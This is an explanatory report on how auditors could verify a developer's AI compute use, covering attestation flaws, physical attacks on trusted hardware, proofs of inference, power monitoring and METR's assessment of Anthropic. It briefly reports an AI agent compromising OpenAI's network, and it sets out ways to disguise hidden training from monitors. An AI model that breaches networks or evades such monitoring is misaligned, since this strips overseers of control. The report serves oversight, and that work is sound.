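A genuine report may also come from the wrong machine. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the protocol checks the integrity of the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the problem. The flaw affected live systems, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp. An auditor should therefore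 compile a list of the cluster's chips on site and accept reports only from those chips. This wouldn't stop every kind of diversion, but it would expose reports from machines outside the cluster.

The list also matters because a chip that never reports leaves no false signature to detect. If 4,000 of the cluster's 5,000 GPUs send perfect reports, those reports give the auditor no evidence about what the other 1,000 did.

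### When the audited company owns the machines

Chip makers built trusted execution environments mainly for cloud customers who don't want the cloud company's software or administrators to read their data. The makers designed them to resist attacks through software. A developer with its own data centre can also open the server and attack the hardware, which the makers' protection mostly doesn't cover.

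In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a machine to extract secret keys from the protected environments on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because Nvidia relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

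The vendors didn't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research did not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. According to noze, Nvidia's white paper on the H100's protected mode also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a different physical attack could interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and could forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. The attacker must control the server and have access to its hardware (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), and a developer that owns its data centre has both.

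Hardware attestation is still useful to an auditor despite these findings. A database administrator who works from home can't carry out a physical attack, and neither can an AI agent that has compromised the company's network, as happened at OpenAI in July. A key locked inside a chip protects against both considerably better than a key in a file. The protection fails when senior managers want a false figure and can send someone into the building, a situation that also defeats IT general controls.

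Forging a report by physical means is harder if the developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider has the machines. The developer would need help from the provider or from an accomplice on the provider's staff. But some cloud providers also invest in the developers they serve, so the auditor should check whether the provider has its own interest in the figure.

### Sealed enclosures or inspections?

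One way to deal with physical access is to use a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that somebody has opened it, or a tamper-responding one, which also destroys the keys. The second kind is safer for records, because a company could explain away a broken seal as a maintenance accident but can't make a chip sign with a destroyed key. However, a knock during a repair could set it off by mistake, and the company could lose a working GPU.

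Sealed hardware already exists for other uses. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These belong to a series for equipment outside data centres. A server full of GPUs is harder to seal because it is much larger, needs cooling and has many cables. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures, and O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

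Inspectors can check servers for tampering without new chips. The example cluster's 5,000 GPUs would fill 625 eight-GPU servers. If hours are spread evenly across the servers, and tampering with a server can falsify only that server's hours, hiding 5 percent of the total requires tampering with at least 32 servers. Inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of opening at least one of the 32. They would still have to recognise the alteration and arrive before the company could undo it, so they would probably also need seals or cameras between visits.

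A random sample of 60 from 626 servers would miss the one that runs the central logger about nine times in ten, and tampering with that server could falsify the whole total. The auditor should therefore always inspect it. Since the company needs only a few logging servers, it could also keep them in a locked cage that its staff can't enter without the auditor. For an ordinary assurance engagement, this seems a more practical starting point than waiting for sealed GPUs. The cage protects the log and its signing key, but the GPUs outside it could still send the logger false data.

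### Fingerprints of a model's answers

Another approach is to check the computation and ignore the hardware. *Sable* (2026) lists four possible kinds of evidence that a model produced an answer: trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs.

TOPLOC fingerprints the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a language model calculates as it produces an answer. The operator stores a compact fingerprint of the largest activations with each answer. A verifier who has the same model can later run the prompt and the answer through it and check that the activations match the fingerprint within a small tolerance. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the words of a finished text at once. If the operator had used a smaller model, the activations would differ.

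Song points out that such methods work when the verifier has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the full text the model saw, which an ordinary customer never has. An auditor may be in a better position, because a developer could let the auditor rerun a random sample of calls on a prepared machine at the company, without the weights or prompts leaving the building.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) proposes that the operator commit to the activations in a Merkle tree and reveal only a few of them. It reports that this takes milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier cryptographic system, takes more than six minutes on the same model. The new method is faster because it relies on "separability", roughly the observation that different models produce distinguishable activations, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions.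 An auditor would need to know how well separability holds when a company tries to imitate another model.

### Cryptographic proofs and their cost in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. For a language model, the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It can then prove that an answer came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof without seeing them.

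Proving a large model's computation used to take too long to be practical. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs for the same model at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

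Proving still takes far more GPU time than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the normal GPU time across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, once per model. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

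| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds | About 6 MB, including weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MB |

An auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample of calls instead of all of them. If each of the invented gateway's 1,000,000 calls resembled FlashProve's 1,024-token test, proving them all would take about 2,600 GPU-hours and produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs. Proving a random sample of 3,200 would take about eight GPU-hours and produce about 60 gigabytes, and the sample would very probably include a false call even if only 0.1 percent of all calls were false. The developer would have to commit to the hashes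 of all the calls before learning which ones the auditor had chosen. Real agents' calls often have much longer inputs, so proving them could take many times more GPU time and storage.

A proof may also fail for an honest company. Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, so the order of the calculations affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. As *Sable* explains, a model's results can therefore depend on how the server groups requests, and one changed token alters every later one. FlashProve avoids this by generating proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song objects that companies don't serve that version. If the normal model's answer differs from that version's, the company can't produce a valid proof of it.

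FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, checks random parts of the normal calculation and allows for rounding. By default, it takes 105 samples from each of three pools. A provider that falsified half of one pool would have a 2^−105 chance of passing on each attempt, or about 2^−41 across 2^64 attempts. But a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof. By the same formula, a 5 percent limit would take about 4,260 samples.

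Sampling can also reduce the work needed to prove a large model's computation. *Sampled Layerwise Proofs*, the method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), commits to the values at every boundary between parts of the model, then proves only some of the parts. Doubling the input to a small model from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of that time goes to the weights. One proof covering many requests can therefore take less time than separate proofs.

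The software that makes and checks proofs can have errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove FlashProve's security guarantees. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so a person has to compare them. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

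### What a proof contributes to a usage figure

Proofs of computation could support part of OpenAI's figure of $600 a day. The figure would be too high if a cheap model had answered calls that the log attributed to an expensive one, and proofs for a sample of calls could rule this out. They wouldn't show whether the calls came from a researcher's agent or from a script sending meaningless requests to raise the total, and they provide no evidence about calls missing from the log.

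Training is much harder to prove than inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a proving time of two to four minutes for one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to all of the example cluster's work, the cluster would need about 220 years to prove the quarter's 9.64 million chip-hours.

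Even a complete proof that took little compute to produce wouldn't establish how many chip-hours a job used. Song describes the claim as possession of a valid record of the computation, regardless of which GPU ran it. If job 4102 evaluated a model and the company proved every answer, the proofs would be equally valid whether the company had run the evaluation once, using 352 chip-hours, or twice, using 704.

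## How could job records be shown to add up to all the compute used?

Neither a proof of computation nor a test of the job records can establish how much compute a company used in total. Compute accounting starts from the hardware instead. A data centre can supply only so many chip-hours in a month, and the company has to account for all of them:

chips × hours = declared jobs + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

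If the company leaves a job out of the scheduler records, the job's hours move into the remainder. To keep those hours out of the remainder, the company has to pass them off as idle time, downtime or part of another job, or hide the chips.

### A month on 10,000 chips

In this illustrative month, a cluster of 10,000 chips is available for 720 hours.

| | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
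| Capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Declared jobs | 6,300,000 | 87.5% |
| Idle time | 500,000 | 6.9% |
| Downtime | 250,000 | 3.5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 150,000 | 2.1% |

The remainder comes to half an hour per chip per day. That could be the minutes that servers spend cleaning up between jobs, or it could be 208 chips running an undeclared job all month. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the hidden job reached 40 percent of that rate, it performed:

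150,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

A former US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The 2.1 percent remainder is about twice 10^23 and a fiftieth of 10^25. On a cluster ten times larger, it would reach 10^25 in under five months.

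Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous training runs, so an amount of compute missing from the job records that looks harmless this year may not be harmless later.

Whether a 2.1 percent remainder is acceptable depends on the claim. It would be below a 5 percent materiality threshold for a claim about total use, but far too large for a claim that the company trained no undeclared model with more than 10^23 operations. The other terms in the equation also need testing, because errors in them can be larger than the remainder. If the company overstated its declared jobs by 5 percent, or 315,000 chip-hours, it could hide that much undeclared use, more than twice the remainder, and the equation would still balance.

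### An inventory the company can't shrink

If the company leaves 500 chips off its inventory, the stated capacity falls by 360,000 chip-hours, and the remainder stays the same whatever those chips do. The auditor therefore needs a chip count that doesn't depend on the company's own list.

Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners record their chips, the chips' locations and any sales. Inspectors would count the chips and check their identifiers, while cameras and jointly monitored entrances would show whether any left or arrived. They think a registry could be ready within a year, but the closest existing records in the United States are incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the government's export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. Purchase invoices and electricity records can give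 the auditor a rough check on the total.

The auditor should test the inventory in both directions. Picking servers in the hall and looking for them on the list reveals chips that the company left off, while picking entries from the list and looking for the servers reveals listed chips that are missing from the hall. The second test can fail if the auditor checks only the labels on the servers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find.

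Replica chips would also defeat compute accounting, because the records could show the chips as idle in one building while the real ones worked in another. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check visitors' and guides' credentials, look for altered labels and check that the equipment runs. They suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with a signed report from the powered-on chip.

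They also suggest demanding specific, randomly chosen chips, to be delivered within 24 to 48 hours. This shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since data centres already replace faulty chips. NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre, replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 GPUs a year because of faults. A company's auditor could do the same test on site by watching a technician remove a chip from a server.

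The auditor needs a dated record of chip arrivals and removals, checked by surprise counts during the year, because a count on 31 December doesn't establish how many chips the company had in July.

None of these checks would reveal a data centre that the company hasn't disclosed. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. An audit firm can't monitor factories, but it can question staff. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Interviews need no new technology, but a small group of loyal employees could keep a secret. AI agents may also reduce the number of people who need to know it.

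### Chips that are supposed to be doing nothing

The month's downtime is equivalent to 347 chips being out of service all month. At NCSA's replacement rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would replace only about four a month, so most of the downtime must have other causes, such as network faults or software upgrades. The auditor can ask to see the repair record for each long outage.

An administrator can mark a healthy server as down, log in to it directly and run a program that the scheduler doesn't record. They can do the same on a chip listed as idle, because "idle" means only that the scheduler hasn't assigned it a job. To prevent this during a long outage, the company can unplug the server. For the short gaps between jobs, the auditor needs a measurement from outside the server's software.

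Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a supply-current monitor that treats idling as a kind of declared work, alongside reading prompts and generating text. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling on the test day.

The result depends on how the verifier uses the recordings of declared work. One set trains the monitor to recognize that work, and a second sets the threshold for how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake. When idling was only in the second set, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms.

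The verifier can occasionally run known training to check that the monitor still detects it, but this won't expose every failure. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 in the second set made the monitor miss all of one kind of disguised training, though it still caught more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training.

Kimpson tested one GPU running a small model and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 such monitors would produce about 800,000 false alarms a month. A company's auditor might instead monitor a random sample of servers and investigate only when several raise alarms together. An alarm means only that the chip's work didn't match the declaration, not that the chip was training a model.

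### Research, training or serving?

If the company publishes a breakdown, the declared jobs also need correct labels. Physical signals can distinguish some kinds of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one GPU running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a version hardened against such disguises, but not trained on the one being tested, caught at least 99 percent of the training.

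These classifiers may not transfer well to another company's workloads. On Kimpson's recordings, the hardened version labelled every sample of prompt reading as training. The original version made few such errors but completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the chip.

Metering a whole data centre takes much less equipment. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a day, the detector still caught at least 87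 percent of those runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more compute.

That detector looks for training where the operator has declared inference. A research cluster trains models openly, so an auditor learns little from finding training there. Signals are also too coarse for the breakdown that Chan and colleagues proposed, because an evaluation, an internal coding agent and a paying customer's chat can all be inference on the same model. To tell these apart, the auditor has to see where the requests came from and which program handled them.

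A company can make a job's label easier to check by limiting what the chips running it can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could answer text requests, which need little data, but couldn't exchange the much larger updates that training across many pods normally requires. An auditor could check the limit by inspecting the network equipment, without reading any code. But the limit might block image or video services, and it wouldn't stop a pod from training a small model by itself. New methods of distributed training might also need less bandwidth.

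Estimating total work from energy use is less promising, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared job performs 100 operations, and an honest run could use anywhere from 8 to 10 units of energy for each. If the operator runs the job at 8 units per operation, it uses 800 units, while the highest plausible honest total is 1,000. The operator could then run 40 hidden operations at 5 units each without exceeding that total.

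*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. With the strictest additional conditions, including a rerun of the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the 10,000 chips, the meter could miss about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in the month, seven times the estimate for the remainder.

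### A certificate for every chip-hour

Workload certificates would give the auditor much more detail. Baker and colleagues suggest that each certificate state how many chip-hours the work took. The company could still withhold the certificate for job 4102, but that would add 352 chip-hours to the remainder. Compute accounting therefore gives the company a reason to hand over every certificate.

The method would catch missing jobs and false run times. It could fail if a cluster mixed chips that issue certificates with chips that don't, since the chips without certificates could do unrecorded work for the others. Baker and colleagues propose that chips check one another before they exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections that could show which chips worked together. Neither proposal shows what disguised code was for.

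Cost is a bigger obstacle for now. Replacing this cluster's chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use to estimate the cost of replacing insecure hardware. The separate guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose might make it unnecessary to replace the AI chips, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of workload monitoring is two to five years away.

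Devices that record the traffic between chips could work with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single device could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### Rerunning a sample of the jobs

An auditor can also check what a declared job did by running part of it again. For a training job, the company saves the code, the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, meaning copies of the model's weights rather than signed hashes of a log. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, resumes training from the first on a trusted machine and checks whether it leads to the second. For inference, the auditor reruns a random sample of requests.

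The auditor could divide the month's 6.3 million declared chip-hours into 63,000 segments of 100 chip-hours and pick 300 to rerun. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The reruns would use 30,000 chip-hours, or 0.5 percent of the declared total. A trusted room with 64 chips could finish them in about 20 days, although some large models wouldn't fit on that many chips.

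A rerun would expose an "evaluation" that changed the model's weights, because it would change them too. It wouldn't show which chips did the original work, so a company could run the declared job at an undeclared site, submit the checkpoints from that run and use the declared chips for something else.

An honest job may also fail to reproduce. Rounding is one cause, and Baker and colleagues list several others:

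- Many programs use random numbers, so the company has to record the starting value, or seed, for each sequence.
- Some models send a request to different parts of the network depending on which other requests arrive with it. The auditor then has to rerun the whole batch.
- Different types of chip can produce different results, so the trusted machines should match the originals.

Whole-number arithmetic removes most of the rounding problem for inference. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, but GPUs often run faster when the order of calculations can vary. For training, the auditor may have to accept small differences. In some experiments, these differences were much smaller than those caused by cheating, though researchers have tested few ways of cheating.

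A developer might join checkpoints from two different training runs and present them as one. Random reruns would probably miss the single false step where they meet, so the auditor should also check every step for a sudden jump in the weights. Another defence is to require the developer to train on its data in a random order it can't choose. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, and reinforcement learning may make up much of a research cluster's work. Crashed jobs and short experiments often have no usable checkpoints, so for those the auditor still depends on the controls over the scheduler records.

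### Did the job need that many hours?

A company can also run a real job and exaggerate its size. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this: claim to have run the same job repeatedly, add calculations whose results the program never uses and then skip them, or predict a model's answers without fully running it. The auditor can look for duplicate jobs and ask for the model's intermediate values, but unused calculations are harder to find.

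Baker and colleagues also propose three ways to work out how many hours the declared jobs explain. The simplest assumes that they ran efficiently:

explained chip-hours = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Each chip in the example performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40 percent utilisation. If the auditor assumes 45 percent, the same verified work accounts for only 5.6 million of the 6.3 million declared chip-hours. The unexplained 700,000 chip-hours are almost five times the original remainder, even though the company has done nothing wrong. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so this estimate depends heavily on how well the auditor understands the job.

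The second way is to estimate how many operations the chips performed and limit how far that number may exceed what the job required. Some excess is normal, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, but a company could use that allowance to hide other work. The third way is to compare each chip's physical signals with those expected from a verified job, but a company might find a way to finish the job sooner while keeping its signals the same.

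A company's auditor can test the declared chip-hours more directly by timing the reruns on the same type of chip. If segments declared at 100 chip-hours usually take 80, the company either overstated them by a quarter or ran them inefficiently. The test works only if the auditor also reads the code, since a program can contain deliberately slow steps.

### Which parts does one company's auditor need?

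These designs come mostly from research on agreements between states that don't trust one another. Scher and Thiergart's report is from November 2024, and the other three are from 2025.

| Design | How it would account for compute | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six separate layers, including certificates, reruns combined with sensors, and staff interviews | New devices and methods for the technical layers |
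| Scher and Thiergart | A chip registry, physical counts, reruns, and limits on what chips can do | Broad access for inspectors, or several years of development |
| Petrie and colleagues | A guarantee processor that reports on each chip's work | Tamper-proof hardware that states would trust |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Secure meters and verified connections between chips | Chip changes and research on tampering and privacy |

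Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how the terms fit together, but they aim to catch thousands of chips used for several months, and the 208 hidden chips are fewer than their method is meant to catch. Scher and Thiergart's plan could start soonest, but it would mainly check whether a cluster took part in a large training run, which leaves most of a company's labels untested. The hardware designs could eventually provide more detail with less access to secrets. O'Gara and colleagues consider outside auditors as users, but their report mostly lists mechanisms and open questions and doesn't give a complete method of accounting.

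A yearly assurance engagement can do without much of this machinery, because the company agrees to the work and the auditor is bound by confidentiality. Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors with enough access can replace technology that isn't ready. An auditor can read the code in the company's office instead of relying on a sealed machine, which two rival governments may need to compare code without revealing it. Tamper-proof enclosures and traffic recorders are worthwhile mainly if the auditor suspects senior managers of organising the deception.

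The auditor needs a dated chip inventory, evidence from outside the scheduler for idle time and downtime, and reruns of a sample of jobs. This work has to happen throughout the year. The company may delete a July checkpoint long before a visit the following January, so within days of each job the auditor should choose which segments to rerun and have the company keep the files. If the company rents its chips, the provider has to supply some of the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies allocate to customers, but they rate the idea as new and only moderately effective.

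A narrower claim needs less evidence. To support a statement that at least 352 chip-hours went to evaluations, the auditor can verify job 4102 and ignore the rest of the cluster. A claim about a share of all compute used requires the whole equation. Suppose 2.52 million of the month's declared chip-hours, or 40 percent, were research, and another 150,000 chip-hours are unexplained. Research then made up between 39.1 percent of all compute used, if none of the unexplained chip-hours were research, and 41.4 percent, if all of them were. The company could publish that range without explaining the 150,000 chip-hours, provided the auditor had tested the labels and the other terms.

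## What do laws, standards and outside assessors check today?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examine some of its internal compute and usage data. METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research and published the results on 5 November. The study shows how much access a developer will currently give outside assessors, and how far that access falls short of an assurance engagement.

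### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time equalled about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the number of staff as six because it counts the people in an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October, not full-time equivalents.

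*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (two stages of training), the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny adds headcount and AI usage, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds employee surveys.

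METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that the one-sentence summary by AP (2026) omits. METR also said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. That range is a judgement, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. The calculated 95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is for a narrower result, that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

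METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, a conclusion that depends directly on compute records. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. If the compute data had left out a cluster that began operating in late 2025, extra compute could have caused part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI.

### What METR could test at source

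*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the use of unreleased models. METR could therefore reanalyse those models' benchmark scores but couldn't rerun the benchmarks. An auditor who only reruns the query behind a chip-hour total is likewise working from recorded data without checking it at source. To test training compute at source, METR would have had to trace the totals to scheduler records and then to the chips.

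Some of the other evidence came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Agent usage records would be a better guide to how much employees used the model, but they wouldn't measure how much faster the work went.

The part of METR's plan closest to compute accounting was a check of how much of Anthropic's compute went to capabilities and how much to safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check partway through the work. Such a split depends on job labels, which are the hardest part of a scheduler record to test. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow, and includes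 a snapshot of the company's own figures. METR's November assessment doesn't verify the allocation, though Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such metrics.

METR did carry out one familiar audit test, comparing a published statement with the private figure behind it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

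The difference is small, but the company had used 2 as a dividing line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. The assessment states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks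 and forecasts.

Outside assessments don't always need this much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could say that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject. The earlier report was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers, while the Anthropic assessment was about how a company makes its models better, which is what its competitors most want to know.

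Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Is METR independent enough?

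Seven weeks before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cited METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

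METR's published policies address part of this. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. It can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. During the Anthropic work, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The international ethics code for accountants also treats such a review as a possible safeguard, although taking the person off the team removes the conflict more completely.

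METR is arguably more financially independent than an ordinary audit firm, which is paid by the company it audits, but it has less authority. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so they can replace an auditor but can't go without one. Anthropic can decline METR's individual requests or end the arrangement, and METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

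The staffing objection is harder to judge because the number of people needed depends on the claim being checked. Twenty-eight person-weeks might be enough to test one cluster's chip-hours for a quarter, but it would be very little for tracing all of a large developer's compute, interviewing researchers and estimating AI's effect on their work.

### What ISAE 3000 requires before work starts

A practitioner who accepts an assurance engagement on a compute figure would normally follow IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. The practitioner must first establish that certain preconditions exist. IRBA's *Proposed SAAEPS 1* (2017), from South Africa's audit regulator, explains that the older version only required practitioners to consider these preconditions. Establishing them became a requirement for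 reports dated on or after 15 December 2015.

IRBA's final guidance, *SAAEPS 1* (2018), concentrates on three of the preconditions for an assurance engagement: a rational purpose, an appropriate subject matter and suitable criteria. According to a guide from the software site Ciferi, the practitioner must also expect to obtain enough evidence, and the criteria must be available to the report's users. The accounting firm MHA adds that the information should come from effective, properly managed internal processes and controls. For a compute total, these include the IT general controls over the scheduler and its database.

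METR's main question doesn't yet have suitable criteria. Such criteria should let two competent practitioners reach similar answers from the same data, but reasonable choices of method moved the benchmark estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

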